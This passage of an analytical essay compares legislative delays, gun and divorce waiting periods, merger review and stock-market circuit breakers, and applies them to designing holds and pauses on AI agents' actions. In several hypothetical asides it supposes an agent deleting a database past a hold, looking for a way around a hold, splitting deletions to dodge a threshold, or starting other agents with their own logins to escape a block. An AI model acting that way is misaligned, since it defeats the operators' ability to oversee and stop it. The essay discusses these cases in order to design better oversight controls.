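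The figures alone don't prove this, because the Lords defeated Labour more often than the Conservatives even before the reform, and the Commons can reverse a defeat when the bill returns. Russell therefore also relies on evidence about the government's behaviour, including 70 interviews with members and officials.

### The assisted dying bill

The most recent threat to use the Parliament Acts came in 2026, over a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives with medical help. The Commons had backed it twice, by majorities of 55 then 23. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* that a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments in the Lords, and that critics accused them of deliberately using up the time. The bill fell when the session ended in the spring, before the Lords had finished with it.

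A Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, reintroduced the assisted dying bill almost unchanged. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported that supporters had suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again. That required the Commons to pass the bill a second time, but on 11 September MPs voted it down by 286 to 270. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, calls the result somewhat surprising.

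The Lords could not have killed this bill if the Commons had insisted on it, but the Commons did not. A majority of 23 became a defeat by 16, a change that would have required only about 20 MPs to switch sides. No general election had taken place between the votes, so most of the MPs voting were the same. Some may have had second thoughts, as Labour's 1948 view of delay would suggest, or heard from worried constituents, as the Conservative view would. Different MPs may also have turned up, since the voting totals don't show whether MPs changed their minds or were absent.

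The case fits Bulmer's point that delay works best against an unsure majority. The opponents also had an unusual advantage because the government was neutral and let its MPs vote as they wished. Ministers, who control most of the parliamentary timetable, therefore had little to lose by waiting. The bill's supporters were in a hurry but had much less control over the timetable.

### Arms sales

The US Congress has less power over arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a large sale 30 days before going ahead, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close allies. Congress can use that time to pass a resolution against the sale. But the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers.

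Before 1983, simple majorities in both chambers of Congress could stop an arms sale without the president's signature. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about deportation, that Congress can't cancel the executive's decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress rewrote the arms law to comply, which left it with something much closer to a power to delay sales than to block them.

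Through 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to avoid being overridden. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

The president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019, the Trump administration did this for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. A senior senator had been holding up some of them in the informal review that comes before official notice. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. An emergency exception makes sense when an ally is under attack, but this one weakens the delay because the president,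 who is subject to it, also decides whether there is an emergency.

### Inspectors general

A 2008 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing an inspector general, the watchdog inside a US government department. This delay failed in 2020, when President Trump gave notice that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and put him on leave the same day. Atkinson formally kept the job for the notice period but could no longer do it. In 2022, Congress restricted the use of leave and required the president to give detailed reasons for each removal.

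In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general immediately, without notifying Congress in advance. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

If a law guarantees only a delay, a court may conclude that people who were denied the delay lost very little. The same reasoning would apply if a company's AI agent deleted a database without observing a 48-hour hold, and nobody could have stopped the deletion during the hold.

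The dismissals also differ from a British bill in how the delay is enforced. A bill can't become law over the Lords' objection until the Speaker of the Commons certifies that the government has met the conditions, so skipping the wait achieves nothing. The 30-day notice was only a duty on the president, and the dismissals took effect in practice without it. An instruction telling an AI agent to wait before deleting anything resembles the notice rule, while software that blocks the deletion until the time is up is much closer to the Speaker's certificate.

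### Who is in a hurry when an agent acts

An AI agent loses nothing by waiting, so in the dollar example its discount factor is 1 and the other side gets no concession. A developer could instruct an agent to finish by a deadline, but that might make it look for a way around the hold instead of compromising.

The company that operates the agent is often in a hurry, for reasons that roughly match Tsebelis and Money's three causes of impatience. It wants to look efficient to its customers, it may have a failure to fix, and a client may leave if the work takes too long. Deadlines and money led to a bargain of this kind in the dispute over Compound's Proposal 289, where the winners of a vote gave up their plan before it took effect.

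Suppose a company's agent has to finish moving customer records to a new system by Friday. The hosting platform holds every permanent deletion for 48 hours but offers to carry out soft deletes, which can be undone, at once. A permanent deletion requested on Thursday morning would miss the deadline, so the company has a good reason to switch its agent to soft deletes. The platform has made the outcome safer even though it has no right to refuse a deletion.

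The same offer would achieve little if the work were due in a month, because the company could leave the permanent deletions in the queue and work on something else. If a competing platform deletes immediately, an impatient company may move there. The platform therefore has the most bargaining power when the customer is in a hurry and can't easily leave.

Someone at the company also has to notice the delay and be able to change what the agent does. Two legislative chambers can argue over a single bill for months, but nobody will negotiate over each of an agent's ten thousand actions, so the bargain has to be about general terms, such as which kinds of action can skip the hold and what the company must do in return.

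A peer loses little by delaying a bill, but a programmer who withholds approval from a coding agent is often holding up their own work. The model predicts that the less patient side will give way. Since the agent can wait indefinitely, that side is the programmer who is supposed to oversee it.

An operator that sets its own holds can also remove them. A company rushing to meet a deadline can turn off its own 48-hour hold in a minute, unless someone outside the team with the deadline controls it. Attlee's government, by contrast, needed two years to shorten the Lords' delay because it had to follow the existing rules until it had changed them.

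## Waiting periods for buyers, couples and companies

Unlike a suspensive veto, a waiting period usually gives nobody bargaining power, because it applies to every decision of a given kind and nobody can lift it in return for a concession. It can still change the outcome if the people waiting change their minds, or if somebody else uses the time to check what they are about to do.

*Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes American waiting periods for gun buyers as a way to stop impulsive suicides and angry assaults, and to give police time to find out whether the customer is a straw purchaser, meaning a person who buys a gun for someone legally barred from having one. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia made every gun buyer wait, and four more states did so for certain types of gun. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

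### How cooling off works

A cooling-off period works when an impulse fades before the person can act on it. Suppose a man storms out of an argument and goes to buy a handgun. If the shop can't hand it over for five days, he may no longer want to hurt anyone by the time he can collect it. Nobody has to refuse the sale or know what he intended.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, add two possible effects. The opportunity may pass, for example because the other person has left town. Some people with a short-lived motive may also not start a purchase they can't finish the same day.

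Waiting periods for gun purchases look long enough to help prevent suicide. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, cite research showing that heightened suicidal thinking lasts only a few hours on average, so a two-day wait outlasts most episodes. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* puts the death rate at about 90 per cent for attempts with a gun and 53 per cent for hanging, so a person who switches to another method is also more likely to survive. But a wait doesn't help someone who already has a gun at home.

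### Handgun waits and homicide

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, including permit systems that delay purchases. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted or dropped a wait with changes in other states over the same years. States with a wait had about 17 per cent fewer gun homicides than they would otherwise have had, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't rise, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

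A state might introduce a waiting period at the same time as a new policing strategy, which could have reduced the killings itself. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on handgun sales by licensed dealers from February 1994 until an instant background check replaced the wait in November 1998. The Act created new waits in only 19 states, because the others already had one or ran their own instant checks. Those 19 states hadn't chosen the timing, which makes this closer to an experiment. The estimated reduction was again 17 per cent.

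One weakness of the Brady result is that the Act introduced background checks along with the wait. To separate the two, Luca and colleagues relied partly on eight states that gained checks without a new wait. Without this adjustment, the estimated fall is only about 10 per cent and could easily be due to chance. An earlier study of the Act, by Ludwig and Cook in 2000, found no clear effect on violent crime, but Luca and colleagues argue that it misclassified several states that already had waits.

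*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, estimates that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 1 per cent, with a 53 per cent chance that they reduce them at all. Plausible effects range from a 13 per cent reduction to a 14 per cent increase, which excludes Luca and colleagues' figure. The RAND study measured year-to-year changes in the first five years after a law began, whereas Luca and colleagues compared averages over much longer periods. It also assumed from the start that a single gun law rarely changes deaths by more than about 20 per cent, which pulls its estimates towards zero.

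Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, avoided the problem of why states change their laws by studying a period when almost none did. Americans rushed to buy guns after Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School a month later. Over the next six months, handgun sales in states that delayed purchases fell by 14 per cent relative to other states. Homicide rates fell by 3 per cent on the same comparison, entirely because of fewer gun killings. People in those states had searched online for guns just as much, so the delay seems to have stopped some of them from completing a purchase.

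The extra killings in states without delays tended to follow arguments, often at home, so the buyers may have had no violent plans when they bought the gun. In states with delays, people lost the wish to own a gun, rather than the intent to kill with it, as in the usual account of cooling off.

### Handgun waits and suicide

The cooling-off argument is stronger for suicide than for homicide, but the estimates are no more settled. Luca and colleagues found that waits reduced gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. When they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the reduction shrank to 1 to 4 per cent, and a rise in non-gun suicides offset it. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found a reduction of 2 to 5 per cent, with no significant rise in non-gun suicides.

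Donohue and colleagues think that older methods exaggerated the effect. Those methods sometimes compare a state that has just adopted a waiting period with one that adopted it earlier, where the law's effect may still be growing or shrinking. In their own data, they found a 7 per cent fall in gun suicides with the older method, but only 3.3 per cent when they limited the comparison to states whose laws had stayed the same. This smaller fall was mostly among adults aged 21 to 34.

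Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, report a much larger fall of 12 per cent, using county records from 1959 to 2019, and find that longer waits prevent more deaths. But some of their results are hard to reconcile. The largest fall, 40 per cent, was among people over 55, for whom Donohue and colleagues found no clear effect. When states repealed their waits, gun suicides in that age group fell a further 5 per cent. After repeal, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 per cent, almost three times as much as gun suicides, and it is difficult to see how ending a gun wait could cause that. Hadah and colleagues suggest that other policies may have changed at the same time.

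Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour handgun wait in June 2015. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* estimates that handgun suicides there were about 30 per cent higher over the next four years than they would have been with the wait. The method compares a state with a stand-in built from a weighted mix of other states. Only a tenth of the estimate comes from comparing Wisconsin with its own stand-in, which was a poor match. The rest comes from states whose stand-ins included Wisconsin. The result is barely statistically significant.

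| Study | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer, or 1–4% after allowing for state trends |
| Edwards and colleagues | No significant change | 2–5% fewer |
| Donohue and colleagues | Not studied | 3.3% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | 1% fewer, very uncertain | 2% fewer, uncertain |
| Hadah and colleagues | Not studied | 12% fewer |

A fall of a few per cent in gun suicides is the most believable of these results, since several methods give similar estimates. This figure may understate the effect on people who actually have to wait. Many people who shoot themselves have owned the gun for years, so a small share of all gun suicides could be a large share of those involving a new gun.

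RAND also grades the research as a whole, and the last scheduled edition of its review, published in January, covers 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. The evidence is stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, even though a wait to buy a gun can only work through guns. This is probably because the grades reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, and different studies cover different outcomes.

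### Sales that avoid the wait

Buyers can sometimes avoid a waiting period by buying in a state without one. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which found that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait. Koenig and Schindler note that people have to buy handguns in their own state, so anyone who crosses the border presumably buys a rifle or shotgun, or buys informally.

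Private sales are another bypass. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, federal law requires background checks on sales by licensed dealers but not on transfers between private individuals. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia also require checks on most private handgun sales.

A licensed dealer can sell a gun before the buyer's background check is finished. Most checks take minutes, but if the FBI hasn't reached a decision after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina, which had no waiting period. An FBI examiner put the sale on hold to look into a recent drug arrest. Roof had admitted possessing the drug, and the FBI's director, James Comey, later said that admission should have stopped the purchase. But the arrest record listed the wrong police department,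 and the examiner never contacted the right one. After the three days, the dealer sold Roof the pistol, and in June he murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston.

The hold had given the examiner notice, time and the authority to refuse the sale. It failed because the sale could go ahead if the check wasn't finished before the hold expired. But if sales were blocked until the check was finished, a slow or hostile official could deny people guns by never finishing it. In 2022, Congress allowed up to ten business days for some buyers under 21, but that wouldn't have stopped Roof, who had just turned 21.

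### Divorce in South Korea and China

Divorce laws use cooling-off periods to give couples time to reconcile. Since June 2008, South Korean couples who agree to divorce have had to wait three months if they have young children and one month if they don't. Courts can shorten the wait in urgent cases such as domestic violence.

South Korea's yearly divorce totals can't show how many couples stayed together because of the new three-month wait. Divorces fell from about 124,000 in 2007 to 116,500 in 2008, then returned to 124,000 in 2009. Postponement would produce a rebound like that, because a new three-month wait pushes many of one autumn's divorces into the following year even if every couple still divorces. But divorces had been declining since 2003 and fell again in 2010, to about 117,000, and the financial crisis may have pushed the 2009 figure up.

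Since January 2021, couples in China who register a divorce by agreement have had to wait 30 days, during which either spouse can withdraw. Both must then return in person within the next 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. A Korean or Chinese couple must come back and confirm the divorce, whereas a bill that the House of Lords has delayed needs only a majority in the Commons.

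The fall in China was much larger. The Ministry of Civil Affairs registered about 3.7 million divorces in 2020 and 2.1 million in 2021, a drop of 43 per cent. The drop is larger than the number of marriages saved, because some couples had rushed to divorce before the rule began, the pandemic disrupted registry offices, and fewer people had been getting married. Registered divorces rose again to about 2.6 million in 2023.

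Some couples also avoided the 30-day wait by divorcing in court. Chinese courts granted about 600,000 divorces in 2020, 700,000 in 2021 and a million in 2023. A court divorce is much harder to get when one spouse refuses. The sociologist Ethan Michelson found in *Decoupling* (2022) that judges deny most contested first petitions, including many from women who report domestic violence.

A drop in divorces can thus reflect couples who reconciled, couples who will divorce later, and couples who still want to part but couldn't get a second appointment or persuade a spouse to attend it. Only the first group has had the second thoughts the law is meant to encourage. To tell the groups apart, researchers would have to follow the couples who applied and see whether they were still living together a few years later.

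### Cancelling a purchase

Consumer law often lets the sale go through and gives the buyer time to undo it. The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home from a visiting salesperson. In the European Union, buyers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online or doorstep purchase without giving a reason. These rights resemble a soft delete more than a hold, because the decision takes effect at once but can be reversed for a while.

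Few people seem to use cooling-off periods after a doorstep sale. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that have to offer them, and reported in 2014 that customers rarely cancelled. Buyers may not read the notice, may feel awkward about admitting a mistake, or may be happy with what they bought. The right may still be useful even if few people use it, since a salesperson who expects cancellations has less reason to pressure people. Online shoppers, by contrast, return a lot of clothes, which they can't try on before ordering.

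If the doorstep buyer does nothing, the sale stands, but if the Chinese couple do nothing, their divorce application lapses. Inertia therefore makes the American rule look weaker, and the Chinese rule look stronger, than they would if everyone thought carefully about their decision.

### Why companies wait before a merger

The wait that US law imposes on companies planning a merger gives the government time to investigate. It isn't meant as a cooling-off period, since companies seldom plan mergers on impulse. Before 1976, officials often learned of a merger too late and had to try to split up companies that had already combined. For example, the government sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a potential competitor in 1957, and the two companies didn't fully separate until 1974.

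The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of large deals and, in most cases, wait 30 days. If either agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then usually have to wait until 30 days after both have supplied the material. The agencies issue second requests for only about 2 per cent of deals, so most companies wait a month or less.

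Neither agency can extend the wait forever or block the merger by itself during this review. An agency that objects has to ask a court to stop the deal. Otherwise, the companies can merge once the time is up. The power to delay matters because the agency has enough time to build a case and can take it to a judge, who can refuse.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann tested what this notice and delay achieve. In 2001, the US raised the notification threshold for most deals from $15 million to $50 million. The agencies could still sue over smaller mergers, but they no longer received advance notice of them. Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them.

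That second result suggests that the review had been discouraging companies from proposing some deals, much as the Lords can influence bills that never reach a vote. It doesn't prove that the additional mergers raised prices, because some mergers between competitors are harmless. Even so, Wollmann's study suggests that notice can be worth a lot to someone with the authority to act on it, which is a reason to question the judge's view in the inspectors general case that people denied 30 days' notice had lost little.

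### Hasty users and patient agents

An AI agent that waits two days will probably make the same request again, so a cooling-off period does little to correct the agent's own mistakes. It can help the person who gave the instruction, who may change their mind. Suppose a shop owner loses their temper with a supplier at eleven at night and tells an agent to cancel every contract between them. Writing the letters used to take until the next afternoon, which gave the owner time to calm down, but an agent can send them before midnight. Holding the letters until morning would restore some of that time.

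The default matters here too. If the letters go out at nine unless the owner cancels, the hold helps only if the owner remembers the decision and reverses it, which doorstep buyers rarely do. If they go out only after the owner confirms again, an instruction the owner regrets lapses without further action. For routine work, though, a second confirmation would cause approval fatigue, and some good instructions would lapse because nobody confirmed them.

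Merger review is the better model when the worry is the agent's judgment. A company could hold large deletions for an hour. A reviewer with the power to cancel them could extend the hold by asking what the data is for and which systems still use it, and the clock would start again only when the reviewer had the answers. Most deletions would be delayed by an hour, and the reviewer could spend longer on the few that looked suspicious.

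If the hold had a size threshold like the one for mergers, say 10,000 records, an agent that happened to delete in batches of 9,000 could erase a whole database without waiting. The merger rules deal with a similar problem by counting shares the buyer already owns, so a company can't avoid notification by buying a rival in small pieces. A hold on deletions could likewise count everything the agent had deleted that week.

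The reviewer might also still be waiting for an answer when the hold ran out, as the FBI's examiner was in 2015. Congress had a reason to let gun sales proceed then, because buyers have a constitutional right that officials could otherwise defeat by being slow. An agent has no such right, and although its operator may lose money while a deletion is on hold, that is usually easier to repair than the loss of a database that someone turns out to need.

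## Trading halts in automated markets

On a stock exchange where computers do most of the trading, an error can do its damage in seconds, so a halt has to start automatically, whereas merger officials get a month to review a deal. Most of these halts are circuit breakers, which are strictly delay-only powers because anyone who still wants to sell when trading restarts can do so. Exchanges also record the time of every order, so researchers can study how people traded around a halt in far more detail than they can study behavior during waiting periods for gun purchases.

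### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. A joint report by US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces the crash to one large sale. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

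The sale took place in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already unstable and buyers scarce. At 2:32 pm New York time, an investment company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company, with people entering some of the orders, had taken more than five hours.

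Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts but soon resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In the last 15 seconds before the halt, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28, the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

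At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

### What five seconds allowed

The CME built this pause to interrupt chain reactions among investors' stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's software checks for a chain like this before carrying it out, and automatically pauses trading if the chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent.

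During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction like the one it holds at the start of each day, which sets a single price for the waiting orders. This gave buyers time to place orders before the next sale.

The original seller kept to its plan. Its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest while prices were recovering, so the recovery can't be explained by the seller having finished. CME Group, which owns the exchange, cites the continued selling in the seller's defence and adds that the company made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline.

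The high-frequency traders don't seem to have reconsidered either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Together, the short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale, so the recovery needed buyers with more money who were willing to hold longer.

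CME Group credits the pause with bringing those buyers in. The timing fits, but CME Group has an interest in that conclusion and was urging regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. Prices may have fallen far enough by then to attract bargain hunters, who could have arrived two seconds later without any pause. The software pauses trading only when almost no buyers are left, and a price that has just dropped that far for lack of buyers will often recover on its own. The pause also ended in an auction, which might have helped more than the five-second delay. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare many similar crashes, some with a pause and some without.

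According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short another time. Five seconds is too short for a person to read the news and decide from scratch what the American stock market is worth. If it was enough on 6 May, it was because traders had already been watching the fall for several minutes and many had software ready to place their orders.

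### Shares outside the pause

The E-mini trades only on the CME's platform, so a pause there stops every trade in the contract. Shares trade on many competing exchanges, and the CME's pause applied to none of those. While the E-mini recovered, there were still few buyers for some shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, including sales of some shares for a penny.

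Exchanges later cancelled those trades. This helped people whose stop orders had sold shares for almost nothing, but it could hurt a trader who had bought at the low price and already resold the shares. Uncertainty about which trades would stand also gave traders a reason not to buy during the crash.

When a share's price moved too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in it to let more buyers and sellers arrive. Euromoney's *FX comment* points out that only the NYSE did this, although trading had by then spread across many exchanges. An order could go to another exchange, where there might be even fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) raised these differences in rules as a possible factor in the disruption, and the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said they had made it worse. It is hard to tell how much worse,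 because buyers were scarce on the other exchanges anyway.

Regulators responded with halts that every exchange had to observe. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010 and a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down in May 2012. The newer system sets a moving price band for each share, and no exchange may execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for five minutes. Often no halt is necessary, because a buyer turns up within the 15 seconds.

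The new system had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after falls in China and elsewhere. It halted trading 1,278 times that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that these funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the halts. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of the halts to 327 such products, which is probably an overstatement.

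Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. But safeguards at the NYSE delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that the funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, traders couldn't be sure what a fund was worth, so fewer bought. Fund prices then fell, which set off the halts. Late openings at the NYSE can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile.

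Sellers couldn't avoid these halts by going to another exchange, so the rule had fixed the bypass of 2010. But it treated a fund and the shares inside it as unrelated, and one safeguard triggered another. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* acknowledged that the day had shown a need for improvements.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no automatic stop where it needed one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

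Knight's software was supposed to split each customer's order into smaller ones and stop when they added up to the total. A technician had installed a new version on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused an old setting, which switched on the old code on the eighth server. A change in 2005 had stopped that code from counting the shares it traded, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

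Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty software and described an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which started the old code on those servers too.

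Knight could have disconnected its own system at any time without outside permission, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. At that average pace, the total would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

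A limit that tight might also have blocked legitimate trades, because the account temporarily held positions from several sources. The SEC describes a more precise check that compares the orders leaving the software with those entering it. This would have made the problem obvious, because millions of orders came out for the 212 that went in.

A price-based circuit breaker would have been a poor substitute. The SEC counts 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight did over half of the trading. In many of the other stocks Knight was accumulating, the price probably moved too little to trigger a halt.

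### China's four-day circuit breaker

China adopted circuit breakers for its whole stock market after a crash in the summer of 2015. From 1 January 2016, all trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times at which the index reached each limit.

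| Date | 5% fall: trading stops | Trading resumes | 7% fall: market closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

On the second of these days, investors could trade for only about 13 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days.

China's 15-minute halts lasted 180 times as long as the CME's pause, and prices still fell as soon as they ended. One likely reason is that the sellers were different. In Chicago, one company was selling mechanically, and other investors could see that the price had dropped too far. In China, many investors wanted to get out, and they had no new reason to stay when trading resumed.

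The rule may also have made the falls worse. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news in those days, which would suggest that the circuit breakers were the cause. But a survey on 4 January showed Chinese factories doing badly, and on 7 January the central bank set a noticeably weaker exchange rate for the yuan. Shares also kept falling after the suspension, and Shanghai's main index ended the month about 23 per cent down. Large moves had also been common before the rule existed. The index moved beyond one of the two limits 33 times in 2015.

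### The magnet effect

Critics of the Chinese rule blamed a magnet effect, in which traders trigger a halt by rushing to sell before it locks them in. Jian and colleagues trace the theory to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. Investors who need to sell a lot would normally spread their sales over time. When the price nears the limit, they sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later.

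*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model of how investors share risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that optimists think a share is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 90.

1. While the market is open, the optimists borrow money and buy most of the shares, so the price stays near 100. They can afford to borrow because they can sell quickly if things go wrong.
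2. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them owing more than their shares are worth. They therefore want to pay off their loans before a halt begins.
3. To raise the money, they have to sell to the pessimists, who will pay only about 90.

As the price nears the limit, it depends more and more on what the pessimists think, so even slightly bad news can cause a large drop. In the model, prices swing more widely, trading surges and the halt becomes more likely. According to an MIT Sloan article, Chen and colleagues ran the model with and without a circuit breaker to isolate its effect, and the breaker generally lowered share prices.

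Chen and colleagues also report that market data support the model. They conclude that a circuit breaker does damage when it stops people from trading to share risk, but can leave investors better off overall if most of the trading it prevents is irrational speculation.

Magnet effects are hard to test for because investors still reacting to bad news may push a market from a 4.8 per cent fall to a 5 per cent fall even if the limit has no influence. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, tried to allow for this momentum. They used more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese shares, and found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit. The effect was stronger before the 7 per cent closure than before the 5 per cent halt, as the theory predicts, since a closure traps sellers for longer.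 However, the market reached the limits on only two days, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests.

Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps in the index futures market became more common as the index approached the 5 per cent limit, but further falls became no more likely and ordinary volatility hardly changed. Traders also wanted more immediate trades while the number of waiting offers stayed about the same, which is consistent with a rush. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index moved just as far, being close to the 5 per cent mark had no clear effect on jumps. This comparison is a better test than looking at the breaker days alone, but it depends on only ten jumps in four days.

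The two studies disagree partly because they cover different parts of the fall. Jian and colleagues left out everything after the first halt each day, including the fall from 5 to 7 per cent, where Xiang and Lu found the strongest effect. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude that the halts made the market slower to reach the right price and more volatile.

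A laboratory experiment suggests that a rush to trade needn't distort prices. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* compared nine artificial markets that had either a rule that closed trading, a temporary halt or neither. People traded earlier when they faced a closure, but prices were no further from the true value. The magnet effect is therefore probably real for closures that last all day, but nobody has shown how much of China's crash it caused.

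The American limits are further apart than China's. Trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and the market closes at 20 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the first limit on four days but never the second. China's market reopened only two percentage points from closure, so investors had much more reason to sell quickly. Chen has still questioned whether the American market needed so many pauses during a genuine economic shock.

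### Conditions for a useful pause

A pause that lasts seconds has to start automatically, and its trigger has to measure something that reveals the error. A price trigger worked for the E-mini but would have missed much of Knight's error. A check like the one Knight lacked would compare the number of actions an AI agent takes with the size of its task. If a user asks an agent to archive 200 files and the agent has made 50,000 changes, software can stop it without knowing what went wrong.

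The pause also has to cover every route to the same result, which the NYSE's slowdowns did not. Blocking an agent's access to a database achieves little if the agent has started three others with their own logins. But pausing too much can also cause problems, because stopping one system can deprive another of information it needs, as happened to the funds in August 2015. For example, an agent that can't read the customer list might treat every customer as new.

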